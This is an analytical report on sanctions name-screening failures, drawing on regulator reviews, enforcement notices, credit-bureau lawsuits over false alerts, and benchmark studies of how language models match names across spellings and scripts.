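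The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that the regulator assessed more than 150 firms between February 2022 and May 2026. When test names matched the list exactly, 90% of the alerts raised "correctly identified the relevant sanctioned party". For names with slight differences, such as minor spelling variations, the figure was 75%. Both figures improved during the testing programme.

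Taken literally, these numbers measure precision (the share of alerts that are correct), not recall (the share of listed people found). Suppose two firms each screen 100 altered names of listed people. One raises 80 alerts, with 60 pointing to the right person, and the other raises 40, with 30 pointing to the right person. Both score 75%, but the first has found 60 listed people and the second only 30.

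The FCA presents the figures as evidence that firms were "generally effective" at finding exact names, so it may have meant recall. In that case, firms missed one exact name in ten and one slightly altered name in four. The missed exact names would be more surprising, because exact matching should be easy, and the screen in Huyut's experiment missed none. A live system can do worse because it can lose all or part of a name before it compares anything.

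The figures don't show how firms handled transliteration, because the FCA gives no separate result for Arabic, Cyrillic or Chinese names, and a "minor spelling variation" could be a single wrong letter. A system that tolerates one typing error can still miss the German spelling of a Russian surname. The FCA found that limited testing left some firms unable to easily detect variant names, "including those with non-Latin characters", but it doesn't say how many firms had this problem or how much their results varied. It also doesn't say how many false alerts they had. A firm could have raised its score by lowering its threshold, which would also produce more false alerts.

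Firms' reports to the FCA show why outside tests are necessary. In 2024–25, 70% of the reporting firms said they used automated screening and 81% said they rescreened their customers. Among these firms, 95% had not found a single true match among their clients since 2022, and 98% had found none in the payments they screened. Most probably have no listed customers, but a firm with a broken matcher would also report no matches, and it would have no true matches of its own to test the matcher against.

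### Where names got lost

The 2026 review found that some systems, when preparing listed names for matching, removed titles inconsistently or merged them into the name, and the honorifics then pulled match scores below the alert threshold. With the edit-similarity formula from earlier, "Yuriy Shcherbakov" scores 85 against "Dr Yuriy Shcherbakov" but only 68 against "General Yuriy Shcherbakov", even though the name is spelled identically. "Abdulrahman Khairi" scores 72 against "Sheikh Abdulrahman Khairi".

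Some systems excluded one-word names and names containing digits from matching by default. Names that exceeded a character limit either produced no alert or had to be handled manually. These faults are more likely to affect some naming customs than others, because single names are common in parts of Asia and an Arabic name that includes the father's and grandfather's names can easily be twice as long as an English one. In several cases the firm had to ask its vendor why such names had failed.

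According to Waystone, MAS recommended removing some of this material before matching, including titles, punctuation, company endings such as "Pte. Ltd.", and common words such as "bin" and "s/o" (short for "son of"). This helps with Malay and Arabic names. Removing "bin" raises the edit similarity between "Ahmad bin Ali" and "Ahmad Ali" from 69 to 100. But Bin is also a Chinese given name, so applying the same rule to everyone would reduce Zhang Bin to Zhang, and a system that excludes one-word names might then not screen him at all. Cleaning rules, like the matching method, need to account for a name's origin.

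Ripjar's *Singapore AML Update* (2022) reports more basic problems at some of the Singapore firms. Some used tools that found only 100% matches, and others didn't screen customers' former names. Some relied too heavily on vendors to set their parameters, and many of the resulting systems were ineffective at finding relevant names. RegTech Analyst's *Singapore AML overhaul* says that MAS now requires firms to consider nicknames, aliases and names in different scripts. The article also promotes a vendor's multilingual matching product, so it is weak evidence of exactly what MAS requires.

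The FCA also found errors and omissions in lists from outside vendors, and some updates arrived late or failed. About two-thirds of the firms in its proactive work said they applied list updates within a day. Firms and vendors had decided to leave out whole categories of list data, and some couldn't show that anyone senior had recently reviewed the decision. OFAC accepts that leaving out weak aliases can be sensible. The FCA objects to exclusions that nobody can justify, and its examples of good practice include formal approval and other controls to cover the gap.

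The FCA also found customer records with dates of birth that were missing, incomplete or only placeholders. Unlike a missing date, a placeholder can mislead a reviewer. If a clerk enters 1 January 1900 to get past a compulsory field, that date conflicts with the date in almost every list entry. Under a policy like Huyut's, an analyst or an agent could clear a listed person because of that conflict. Software should therefore treat known placeholders as missing before any person or model sees the record.

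In one FCA case, a retail bank's rules for sounds and spelling variations were inadequate, so it raised no alert and processed payments for a newly listed person. In another, a wholesale bank processed payments that mentioned ships linked to a listed person. Its filter recognised ship names only with certain prefixes or in certain formats, so it missed the plain names.

### What happened to the alerts

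In the breach reports that firms sent to the FCA, the most common causes were deficiencies in screening and in handling alerts, including cases where reviewers wrongly dismissed true matches. These reports cover only breaches that someone discovered, and a breach is easier to discover if there was an alert, so they probably understate the share of listed people who got through because the software never raised an alert.

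Workload contributed to the mistakes. In 2023 the FCA found that many firms had large backlogs of alerts, some of them long-standing. By 2026, about 44% of firms said they resolved name alerts within one working day on average, while more than a quarter took three to five days. Speed can also cause errors. At one wholesale bank, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped the required escalation and missed the connection between salary payments and ships linked to listed people.

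The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) found that some firms dismissed alerts in batches instead of considering each one, or gave generic reasons that didn't explain the decision, according to Ripjar. MAS recommended detailed criteria for clearing alerts, regular quality checks and "four eye checks", in which a second person verifies the result. An AI agent can easily write a separate explanation for every alert, so specific wording would no longer be good evidence of a careful review. The second reviewer would have to check the explanation against the customer's record and the list entry.

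A correct alert doesn't stop a payment by itself. At one retail bank, the controls raised alerts after a new designation, but staff released transactions before anyone restricted the accounts. The causes included poor handovers between teams and manual work when few people were on duty. At another, a card payment and an internal transfer went through after the bank had identified the customer as subject to an asset freeze, because staff had marked the account without cancelling the products attached to it. An agent that resolved alerts in seconds wouldn't have prevented the second breach, and would have helped with the first only if the bank had also restricted the accounts in time.

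## What penalty notices and court cases show

Penalty notices describe individual failures in far more detail than supervisors' reviews do. In January 2026 OFSI published one about Bank of Scotland, which had opened an account for a listed person whose passport spelled his name differently from the sanctions list. OFAC's settlements with American firms describe matches missed for other reasons. Two lawsuits against a credit bureau show how false alerts affected people whose names resembled those of listed people.

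### Bank of Scotland

On 6 February 2023, a man whom Britain had sanctioned on 31 December 2020 opened a personal account at Halifax, a division of Lloyds Banking Group's Bank of Scotland. He was a British citizen and used a UK passport as identification. OFSI didn't name him, but Financial Reporter's *Bank of Scotland fined £160,000 for breaching UK's Russia sanctions* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the account related to Dmitrii Ovsyannikov, a former senior Russian government figure. In 2025, a court sentenced Ovsyannikov to 40 months in prison for sanctions breaches and money laundering.

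According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty*, the forename in the passport had one changed letter and one extra letter compared with the sanctions list. The surname had one changed letter, and the middle name was missing. OFSI calls the letter changes common equivalents in transliteration from Russian to English.

The notice doesn't give either spelling. An invented pair with the same differences is Dmitry Ivanovich Polyakov on the list and Dmitrii Poliakov in the passport, which follows ICAO's transliteration table. The pair's edit similarity is 60, or 81 if the software ignores the patronymic, Ivanovich. Without the patronymic, the Jaro-Winkler score is 94. At a threshold of 85, a match therefore depends on the formula and on how the software treats a missing patronymic. OFSI doesn't disclose which formula or threshold Lloyds used.

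The sanctions screen raised no alert when he opened the account or during the next 18 days. OFSI found that the software couldn't account for the changed letters and that nobody had added other spellings of listed names to the data it searched. Correcting either fault might have been enough to trigger an alert.

The commercial list Lloyds used for its PEP checks included the passport spelling, so the PEP screen raised an alert on 7 February. The bank had no commercial list for sanctions and hadn't copied the spellings from its PEP data into its sanctions screening. OFSI accepts that no rule requires firms to buy commercial lists. It still treated the gap in the bank's sanctions screening as an aggravating factor, because it expects firms with greater exposure to sanctions to use the relevant information they have.

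The PEP alert waited 13 days before a review began on 20 February. A manual search of news coverage then established that the customer was a listed person, but the reviewer wrongly concluded that both the EU and Britain had taken him off their lists, when only the EU had. This human error had nothing to do with transliteration, since the reviewer already knew who the customer was and only needed to check whether the British listing was still in force. The PEP procedure didn't explicitly tell staff to send every possible sanctions connection to a sanctions team, so no specialist caught the error. The bank restricted the account on 24 February, after an internal investigation of a related account had identified him.

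By then the bank had processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39. Four were payments in, totalling £76,000, from another account at Bank of Scotland, and 20 were payments out, totalling £1,383.39. £75,000 of the money paid in arrived between 20 and 24 February, so a correct decision on the first day of the PEP review could have stopped up to 97% of the total. A better sanctions screen could have stopped all of it. If the PEP screen had also missed the name, the reviewer would never have seen the case.

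OFSI could have imposed up to £1 million. It rated the case "serious", the lower of two grades, and set the penalty at £320,000, then halved this to £160,000 because Lloyds had reported the breaches promptly and voluntarily. The reduced penalty was still about twice the value of the payments. Bank of Scotland's parent ran the compliance functions, but the bank was liable because OFSI attributes the conduct of whoever performs those functions to the firm that commits the breach. The same would presumably apply to a firm that used an outside vendor's AI agent to clear its alerts.

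In February 2026 OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) drew four lessons from the case:

- Firms should ask whether their screening can cope with spelling and transliteration variants, and consider commercial lists if their risk justifies it.
- Front-line staff need to know when to escalate, whom to contact and how, because automated screening can fail.
- Training has to keep up with changes in sanctions. Lloyds's training hadn't reflected the greater risk from Russia sanctions after 2022.
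- Firms should report suspected breaches as soon as practicable, even if they have only part of the information.

OFSI's new guidance has lowered the maximum combined discount for disclosure and co-operation to 30%, so a penalty of £320,000 would fall to £224,000 at best.

A firm can also generate spellings of Cyrillic names itself rather than rely on a commercial list. If a list entry includes Дмитрий Поляков, software that applies ICAO's transliteration table will produce "Dmitrii Poliakov" before anyone of that name applies for an account.

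### Microsoft

Many of Microsoft's customers gave their names in the original script, whereas Bank of Scotland had only a Latin spelling to work with. In a settlement OFAC (2023) announced in April 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay $2,980,265.86 for 1,339 apparent violations between July 2012 and April 2019. The company and its Irish and Russian subsidiaries had supplied software and services worth about $12.1 million to listed persons and other customers covered by sanctions, most of them Russian entities or people in Crimea.

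Many customers in Russia and China supplied their order details in Cyrillic or Chinese, which gave Microsoft better evidence than a Latin spelling would have. But its screening didn't recognise listed persons' names in those scripts, and it also missed common variations of their names.

Other weaknesses contributed to the violations:

- In some sales through distributors, Microsoft didn't know who the final customer was.
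- Its screening didn't recognise unlisted companies of which listed persons owned at least half.
- It didn't combine the names, addresses and tax numbers that it held in separate databases.
- It was sometimes slow to recheck existing customers after OFAC changed the list.

Microsoft's screening rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a sanctioned Russian company, but Microsoft employees in Russia then arranged orders for the subsidiary under a pseudonym. Better name matching would be unlikely to catch a false name chosen to evade screening.

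The $12.1 million is the value of all the sales, and OFAC doesn't say how many of the 1,339 violations involved names in Cyrillic or Chinese. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate what the script problem cost.

Microsoft found the violations in a review it started itself, which eventually needed more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers. It also set up a team to investigate possible matches. The team works in 16 foreign languages, including Russian, Chinese, Farsi and Arabic, and compares company documents and addresses as well as names. It has passed the spellings and links it found to a vendor of screening lists, so other firms can benefit from them.

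### Full stops, place names and search settings

Small differences have also caused screening tools to miss matches when both names were in Latin letters. In February 2015 OFAC listed SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian company that sold apps through Apple's App Store. The letters "d.o.o." are the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd". Apple screened its developers the same day and found no match. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019) reports that Apple later attributed the miss to its tool's failure to match "SIS DOO" in its own records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list.

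The difference in capitalization that Apple blamed is probably not the whole explanation. Converting both names to lower case leaves "sis doo" and "sis d.o.o.", which have an edit similarity of 70. OFAC also quotes the list entry as "SIS D.O.O.", and if that form is correct, only the full stops differed. Deleting the full stops makes the names identical, but replacing them with spaces gives "sis d o o" and a score of 78, still below a threshold of 85.

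Apple could also have found SIS through its address, which matched the one OFAC had listed, or through its majority owner, who administered its App Store account and whom OFAC had listed on the same day. But Apple screened only the people it had recorded as developers. It identified SIS in February 2017 after improving its screening tool, but still kept paying another company that had taken over some of the apps. Apple paid $466,912 to settle the case.

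Amazon's screening didn't flag orders to "Yalta, Krimea", although Yalta is a city in Crimea, which was under US sanctions. "Krimea" differs from "Crimea" by only one letter, but the word is so short that this lowers the edit similarity to 83 out of 100. OFAC (2020) also found several hundred instances in which Amazon's system didn't flag the names and addresses of listed persons even when they were spelled correctly. Amazon's processes weren't analysing all the relevant data, a problem that fuzzy matching can't solve. Amazon paid $134,523 over transactions worth about $269,000.

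In July 2014, a subsidiary of the electronics company Cobham was about to ship components to Almaz Antey Telecommunications in Russia, two weeks after OFAC had listed the customer's majority owner, JSC Almaz-Antey. Cobham had set its screening software to "fuzzy" to find partial matches, but the software returned only names that contained every word of the search, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 27, 2018* (2018). A search for "Almaz Antey Telecom" therefore missed JSC Almaz-Antey, whose name doesn't include "Telecom". Cobham's director of trade compliance relied on the empty result and approved a shipment worth $745,322.

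Cobham paid $87,507 in a case involving a subsidiary in Russia that wasn't on the sanctions list. US sanctions covered the subsidiary only because a listed company owned 51% of it. An alert on the parent would have been a false match in the strict sense, since the two companies were different, but it would also have been very useful. A reviewer or agent who clears such an alert merely because the names belong to different companies can miss the ownership link.

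Over nine days in December 2015, Deutsche Bank Trust Company Americas processed 61 payments worth $276,742.90 to accounts at Krayinvestbank, a listed Russian bank. OFAC (2020) found that the payment messages included an almost identical version of Krayinvestbank's name and address, but Deutsche Bank's filter flagged only exact matches. The messages also included Krayinvestbank's international bank code, which was on the SDN list. That code should have produced an exact match, but staff had not added it to the filter, contrary to Deutsche Bank's own procedures.

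The bank had made nearly the same mistake before, when it left another listed bank's code out of its filter. It settled that case for $18,900, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for September 5, 2013* (2013), and OFAC credited it with taking appropriate remedial action. In 2020 it paid $425,600 for the Krayinvestbank payments and $157,500 for an unrelated payment. Orrick's *Compliance lessons in recent OFAC enforcement* (2021) concludes from cases like these that exact-match software is likely insufficient for all but the lowest-risk activities.

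### What failed in each case

The table separates the failures by type. A dash means that the notice doesn't describe a failure of that type.

| Firm | List and customer data | Normalisation and spelling | Settings and scope | Reviewers and other staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Scotland | Sanctions data lacked a spelling that the PEP data had | Changed letters not reconciled | — | Reviewer thought the UK listing had ended |
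| Microsoft | Records not combined; final customers unknown | Cyrillic, Chinese and variant names missed | Late rescreening | Some staff used a pseudonym |
| Apple | — | Letter case and probably full stops | Account administrators not screened | Some payments continued after discovery |
| Amazon | — | "Krimea" missed | Not all customer and order data analysed | — |
| Cobham | — | — | Every search word had to match | Director relied on the empty result |
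| Deutsche Bank | Bank code missing from the filter | — | Exact matches only | Staff didn't follow the procedure for adding codes |

Most of these firms had details besides the name that could have revealed the match. Apple had the right address, Microsoft had addresses and tax numbers, and Deutsche Bank had a bank code. Firms usually check such details only after an alert, but in these cases the details could have triggered one. A system that searches for candidates by name alone cannot use them for that purpose.

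These records can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they include only mistakes that somebody discovered. Cobham's violations were discovered when a prospective buyer of the subsidiary noticed one of the shipments. Apple found its mistake after it improved its tool, and Bank of Scotland found its own while investigating another account. All six firms except Deutsche Bank then reported themselves.

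Few cases are published. OFAC's list of enforcement actions for 2020 has only 16 penalties and settlements, covering many kinds of conduct. Counting the cases about transliteration can't show what share of all missed matches it causes. The notices do establish that ordinary spelling differences have caused screening systems at large, well-resourced firms to miss matches, and they explain how this happened.

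### Sandra Cortez

False alerts are more visible to the people they affect. Sandra Cortez, born in Chicago in 1944, went to a car dealership in Colorado in March 2005 with a credit score of about 760. The dealership obtained a report from the credit bureau TransUnion that contained eight entries headed "input name matches name on the OFAC database". The listed person was Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971, according to ASIS International's *Credit Reporting Agencies Responsible for Watch List Errors* (2010).

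The dealership's finance manager had never seen an OFAC alert before. The report didn't explain what the alert meant or whom to contact about it, according to the appeal court's opinion in *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (McKee, 2010). The manager asked Cortez whether she had ever lived abroad and said he would have to check with the FBI. Meanwhile, the dealership had her car keys and her down payment. She later wrote that she had spent six and a half hours there. That evening the staff decided she "probably" wasn't the listed person, and she got the car.

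Removing the alerts was harder. Cortez contacted TransUnion four times, but its staff told her that her report had no OFAC alerts. TransUnion showed the alerts in the version it gave to lenders but never in the version it gave to consumers. After she sent copies of the lender's report, TransUnion warned her in a form letter that it would treat her request as "frivolous" unless she named the account she was disputing. In May 2005 the company wrote that the disputed information didn't appear on her report. The dealership obtained a new copy in June, and it still had four OFAC entries. So did the report a landlord obtained a year later, when she was trying to rent an apartment.

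Cortez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". TransUnion argued that the Act didn't cover the alerts, partly because an outside company, Accuity, stored the OFAC data. The appeal court rejected this in 2010 and held that a jury could reasonably find that TransUnion should have taken steps such as comparing dates of birth. Cortez's date of birth was on the same report as the alerts. The jury had awarded $750,000 in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $100,000. The appeal court upheld the reduced amount, along with $50,000 in compensation. It called the failure to use an available date of birth "reprehensible", according to the National Law Review.

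### TransUnion v. Ramirez

Six months after that ruling, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California with his wife. The salesman refused to sell to him, saying Ramirez was on "a terrorist list". TransUnion's report had matched him with Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. Ramirez was born in 1976, and the report included dates or years of birth for all three men. His wife bought the car in her own name.

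The appeal court's opinion in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (Murguia, 2020) describes how the matching worked. Accuity's software compared only first and last names and at first accepted similar spellings, so "Cortez" matched "Cortes". TransUnion added OFAC alerts to credit reports on the basis of a name alone, but required at least one further identifier for all other information, such as bankruptcies and tax liens.

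After the Cortez ruling, TransUnion began to require identical first and last names, which reduced its false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. This rate is presumably the share of consumers it wrongly flagged, because TransUnion had no data showing that any of its alerts was correct. At 0.5%, the product would still flag 5,000 people in every million.

TransUnion had reduced false alerts by making the name comparison stricter. This spared people like Cortez, whose surname differed from the listed one by a letter, but not Ramirez. The stricter comparison would also miss a listed person whose passport had a single letter changed, as in the Bank of Scotland case. Comparing dates of birth would have cleared both Cortez and Ramirez without excluding any spelling variants. OFAC had warned TransUnion in October 2010 that a product without "rudimentary checks to avoid false positive reporting"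 could harm innocent consumers.

When Ramirez asked for his credit report, TransUnion sent one with no mention of OFAC. A separate letter then told him his name was a "potential match" but didn't explain how to dispute it. He cancelled a family holiday abroad because he was worried about what the match might lead to. TransUnion removed the alert after he consulted a lawyer and wrote to the company.

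Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, himself included, who had asked for their reports between January and July 2011 and received the same kind of letter. During those months, TransUnion sent the reports of 1,853 of them to possible lenders. The class leaves out people TransUnion wrongly flagged who never asked for a report and so may not have known about their alerts.

A jury awarded each person $7,337, or about $60 million in total. The appeal court reduced this to about $40 million, roughly ten times what the five American firms above paid OFAC for their missed matches. A firm that passes unchecked alerts to other businesses could therefore be badly wrong to assume that false alerts cost almost nothing.

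The Supreme Court then narrowed the case in June 2021, ruling five to four that only people who had suffered concrete harm could sue for damages in federal court, as Howe explains in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*. The 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could sue over the inaccurate alerts, but the other 6,332 couldn't, because an error in a file that nobody outside the company had seen didn't count as concrete harm. Only Ramirez could continue with the claims about the confusing letters, since nobody else had shown that they had even opened theirs.

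The ruling was about who could sue and didn't approve TransUnion's matching. The majority assumed, for the purpose of the decision, that the company hadn't done enough to prevent false alerts. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas objected that Congress had given consumers rights that the Court was preventing them from enforcing.

These cases offer limited protection to customers whom a bank flags in its own screening. The Act applies to reports from credit bureaus, so it probably would not cover a bank's internal alert. A delayed payment could count as concrete harm, but the customer would need another law to sue under.

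### Common names

Both plaintiffs had Spanish surnames, and the software's handling of Spanish names contributed to both false alerts. Many Spanish speakers have two surnames, usually one from each parent, as in the listed names Cortes Quintero, Ramirez Aguirre and Ramirez Rivera. A search that compares one first name and one last name can match on "Sergio" and "Ramirez" and ignore "Humberto" and "Aguirre", which distinguish the listed man. The same method is likely to cause problems with long Arabic names.

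How common a name is also matters. Matching on names alone would repeatedly flag everyone who shares a listed person's name, including all 50 or so customers with the common name at the invented bank used earlier. ABC News' *Colo. Grandma's Credit Report Falsely Labeled Her a Terrorist* (2012) quotes Cortez's lawyer, James Francis, as saying that credit bureaus did nothing to rule out false matches for people with common names.

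The penalty notices and court cases don't show how often screening harms people of each origin. Two plaintiffs are too few to show how often people with Hispanic names are wrongly flagged compared with others, and neither case measures the effect on people with common Arabic or South Asian names. A comparison would need the number of people screened in each group as well as the number flagged, because a large group can have many false alerts even if its rate is low.

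A 2020 complaint, *Al Shaikli v. Trans Union LLC*, involved an Arabic name. The plaintiff alleged that TransUnion was still matching people by name alone. He also argued that calling someone a "possible" match doesn't make an alert accurate enough, quoting an earlier ruling that the legal standard "requires more than merely allowing for the possibility of accuracy". TransUnion had changed "match" to "potential match" in November 2010, three months before Ramirez went to buy his car, but it still hadn't compared the dates of birth.

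## Experiments in which language models judge pairs of names

Unlike TransUnion's name-only software, a language model can compare every detail in two records at once, and it may match "Int'l" with "International" without a rule written for it. Several research groups have given models hundreds or thousands of pairs and asked whether they match. The models usually make far fewer false matches than letter-comparison software, but they don't consistently find more of the true matches, and names in other scripts cause some of the worst losses.

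### Company names and addresses

Allen and Hatfield took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. They compared each one with four strings, making 2,756 comparisons in all: an identical string, an unrelated one, the same name or address written differently, and a similar one that should not match. For example, "Mellat Insurance Company" should match "Mellat Ins. Co." but not "Mellot Insurance Corp." OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed the close variants, and the researchers reviewed them in small batches.

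Eight other models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four developers, scored every pair from 0 to 100. Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models made 92% fewer false matches than the weighted ratio, the best of the letter-based methods, and found 11% more true ones. The smaller models found just as many true matches and made 80% fewer false ones.

Part of the models' advantage in finding matches came from handling abbreviations, which ordinary software can also do. On the raw text, the models found about 40% more true matches than the average letter-based method. After Allen and Hatfield cleaned the text with a few dozen rules, such as replacing "ltd" with "limited", the gap shrank to about 17%. The models' advantage in avoiding false matches hardly changed.

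The models gave most pairs a score near 0 or near 100, so moving the threshold made little difference to their results. The threshold is therefore easier to choose but less useful. If a model gives a true match to a listed company a score of 5, lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 won't catch it.

None of these figures measures matching across transliterations. Allen and Hatfield left out individuals' names because OFAC's lists contain many phonetic transliterations of them, which they considered out of scope. They also used only ten countries, chosen because they could check the names themselves, and all ten write in Latin letters: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They report that the most common original languages on OFAC's lists are languages such as Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi.

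The test may even reward models for relying on vowel differences, which are weak evidence when names are transliterated. Its typical "different" pairs include Havin Bank Limited and Haven Banking Co., where a changed vowel is one of the signs of a different company. In transliterated pairs such as Mohammed and Muhammad, or Dmitry and Dmitrii, a changed vowel usually doesn't indicate a different name. A model could do well on this test and still reject the kind of variant that Bank of Scotland's software missed.

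### Sending only the uncertain pairs to a model

The letter-based methods took about seven milliseconds to make 400 comparisons, while the larger models took three minutes on average. At that speed, a larger model would need two and a half hours to check the 20,000 alerts at the hypothetical bank described earlier. Comparing all of the bank's million customers with 10,000 listed names would take more than 140 years if the model handled one pair at a time, so other software still has to select the candidate matches for it to check.

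Allen and Hatfield's solution is a cascade, which works in three steps:

1. If the two strings are identical, the score is 100.
2. Otherwise the software calculates the weighted ratio. Below 45 the final score is 0, and above 98 it is 100.
3. A language model scores only the pairs in between.

The cascade cut the larger models' average time for 400 pairs from 180 seconds to 99 seconds. Using only Mistral Large, the fastest of those models, cut it to 49 seconds. Accuracy stayed almost the same.

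The time saved depends heavily on how Allen and Hatfield built the test. Half of their pairs were identical or unrelated strings, which the cascade can usually settle without a model, so a saving of about half is expected. A bank that used the cascade after candidate generation would have fewer obviously different pairs and save less time. Allen and Hatfield also chose the bounds of 45 and 98 from results on their own data, so the same bounds may miss more matches on other data.

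The lower bound would fail across scripts. Yuriy Shcherbakov and Юрий Щербаков have a weighted ratio of about 7, because the only character they share is the space. The cascade would give the pair a score of 0 without calling the model, even if the model could match the names correctly. A bank that stores names in several scripts would have to romanise them before this step or send all mixed-script pairs to the model. At the upper bound, the cascade would give namesakes a score of 100 without checking their dates of birth.

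### What an F1 score hides

The University of Oxford and OpenSanctions built a much larger test from real sanctions data. *OpenSanctions Pairs* contains 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions, and many of the records include dates, addresses or identity numbers as well as names. OpenSanctions' own analysts had judged most of the pairs while merging duplicate entries. In one pair, the records describe two men called Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different fathers and different national identity numbers, but OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher gave the pair a score of 0.98 out of 1.

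The researchers compared that matcher with nine language models, mainly by F1, a common way to combine precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The rule-based matcher had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 99.4%, for an F1 of 91.3%. GPT-4o had the highest F1, at 99.0%, but the table shows why F1 is a poor guide for sanctions screening. About 769 of every 1,000 pairs were true matches.

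| Method | F1 | Recall | Missed matches per 1,000 pairs | False matches per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Calling every pair a match | 87.0% | 100% | 0 | 231 |
| Rule-based matcher | 91.3% | 99.4% | 4 | 141 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 98.7% | 10 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 92.1% | 61 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97.5% | 96.1% | 30 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 97.8% | 99.3% | 5 | 30 |
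| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 98.7% | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 99.1% | 7 | 9 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored four points higher on F1 than the rule-based matcher but missed about fifteen times as many true matches. This is possible because missed matches and false matches are weighted equally in F1. At the costs assumed earlier, €20 for a review and €500,000 for a missed listed person, the model's 135 fewer false matches would save €2,700, but its 57 extra misses would cost €28.5 million.

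F1 also depends on how common true matches are. Suppose GPT-4o reviewed the invented bank's roughly 19 true and 20,000 false alerts, with the same error rates as in the test. It would keep nearly all the true alerts and about 780 false ones. Its precision would be about 2%, and its F1 would fall from 99% to about 5%, although it would still be very useful to the bank. Claude Opus 4.5 would keep only about 520 false alerts and get a slightly higher F1, even though it would miss more of the listed customers. A bank would learn more from separate counts of the listed people a model misses and the false alerts it keeps.

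Improving F1 can make a screening system worse if it causes the system to miss more true matches. After the researchers used an automatic tool to rewrite the instructions for some models, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 rose from 94.1% to 95.9%, but its recall fell from 98.7% to 94.0%. For DeepSeek's model, F1 rose from 97.8% to 98.2%, but the share of true matches it missed tripled from 0.7% to 2.1%.

### What is in the pairs

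About a third of the pairs in *OpenSanctions Pairs* were labeled as matches automatically. When an analyst decides that two records describe the same politician, the system also merges the linked records of the offices that person held, and the dataset counts each merge as another "true match". Only 38% of the pairs consist of two records about people.

The researchers argue that these automatic matches raise every method's score equally and so don't affect the ranking, but that is true only if every method found them equally easy. If Claude Opus 4.5 got all of them right, its recall on the pairs that analysts judged would be 86% instead of 92%. If most of its errors were on the records of offices, it would be better at matching people than its score in the table indicates. Separate results for people would resolve this uncertainty.

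Pairs that cross scripts have even less influence on the scores. Only 3.8% of the pairs combine a name in Latin letters with one in another script. A model that rejected all of these and judged the rest correctly would still have an F1 of about 97%, well above the rule-based matcher's. GPT-5.2 Pro's test had 800 pairs, about 30 of which would have crossed scripts. The 3.8% excludes spelling variants within the Latin alphabet, such as Hayri and Khairi, and the researchers give no separate result for those.

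The models mostly erred in two ways. They rejected true matches whose names were in different scripts, and they treated small discrepancies, such as a date or identity number that was off by one, as proof that the records described different people. Both errors are bad for sanctions screening because a person's recorded name and birth date often change together when their papers move from one country to another. The second error is partly explained by the instructions, which were to assume that the records matched unless there was a contradiction. A birth date that is one day out can look like a contradiction. A written policy can specify which discrepancies to ignore, as Huyut's did for a swapped day and month.

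The test also starts after candidate generation. An index had already discarded pairs with no shared identifiers or letter sequences, so no analyst saw them. The rule-based matcher's recall of 99.4% therefore means that it kept nearly all the true matches among the remaining pairs. A listed man would be missing from the test if the Latin spelling of his name was too unusual for the index.

### The same people in another script

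Gopal and colleagues isolated the effect of script by asking the same question about the same people and changing only how the names were written. They collected 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, each with a person's usual name and an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. Every name had an established form in both Latin letters and Devanagari. For each person, they also made a non-matching pair using the name of someone else, nearly always someone with the same occupation.

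With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, recognised 35.1% of the same-person pairs in Latin letters and only 8.5% in Devanagari. It correctly rejected more than 99% of the different-person pairs in both scripts. Its results were better with English questions, but the gap between scripts remained. The table shows how often the output of five models was "same person" when the questions were in English.

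| Model | Same person, Devanagari | Same person, Latin | Different people, Devanagari | Different people, Latin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28% | 56% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 28% | 68% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 68% | 15% | 6% |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 83% | 88% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 97% | 98% | 78% | 59% |

Models can fail in opposite ways. In Devanagari, Qwen and Mistral rejected most true matches, while Gemma accepted nearly every pair, including 78% of the pairs of different people. A bank that tested Gemma only on true matches would see excellent results and miss these false matches. Sarvam-M, which its developer adapted to Indian languages, had by far the best balance between the two kinds of error. It is the same size as Mistral-Small and comes from the same family, which suggests that training on the relevant languages helps. But the two derive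 from different versions of Mistral's model, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

The low scores in Latin letters show that the test didn't only measure knowledge of spelling. Some pairs, such as George Eliot and Mary Anne Evans, can be matched only by knowing that both names belong to one writer. The drop in scores between scripts is better evidence of the effect of script, because the aliases were the same in both. Scores also dropped for the 154 pairs closest to ordinary spelling variants, whose Latin forms were more than 80% similar. Qwen recognised 32% of these in Latin letters and 11% in Devanagari.

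In a follow-up with 374 name pairs in Malayalam, another Indian script, Qwen accepted only 5.3% of the true matches. Yet its scores separated true matches from false ones fairly well, as a randomly chosen true match scored higher than a randomly chosen false one about 92% of the time. The model's threshold for answering "yes" was much too high.

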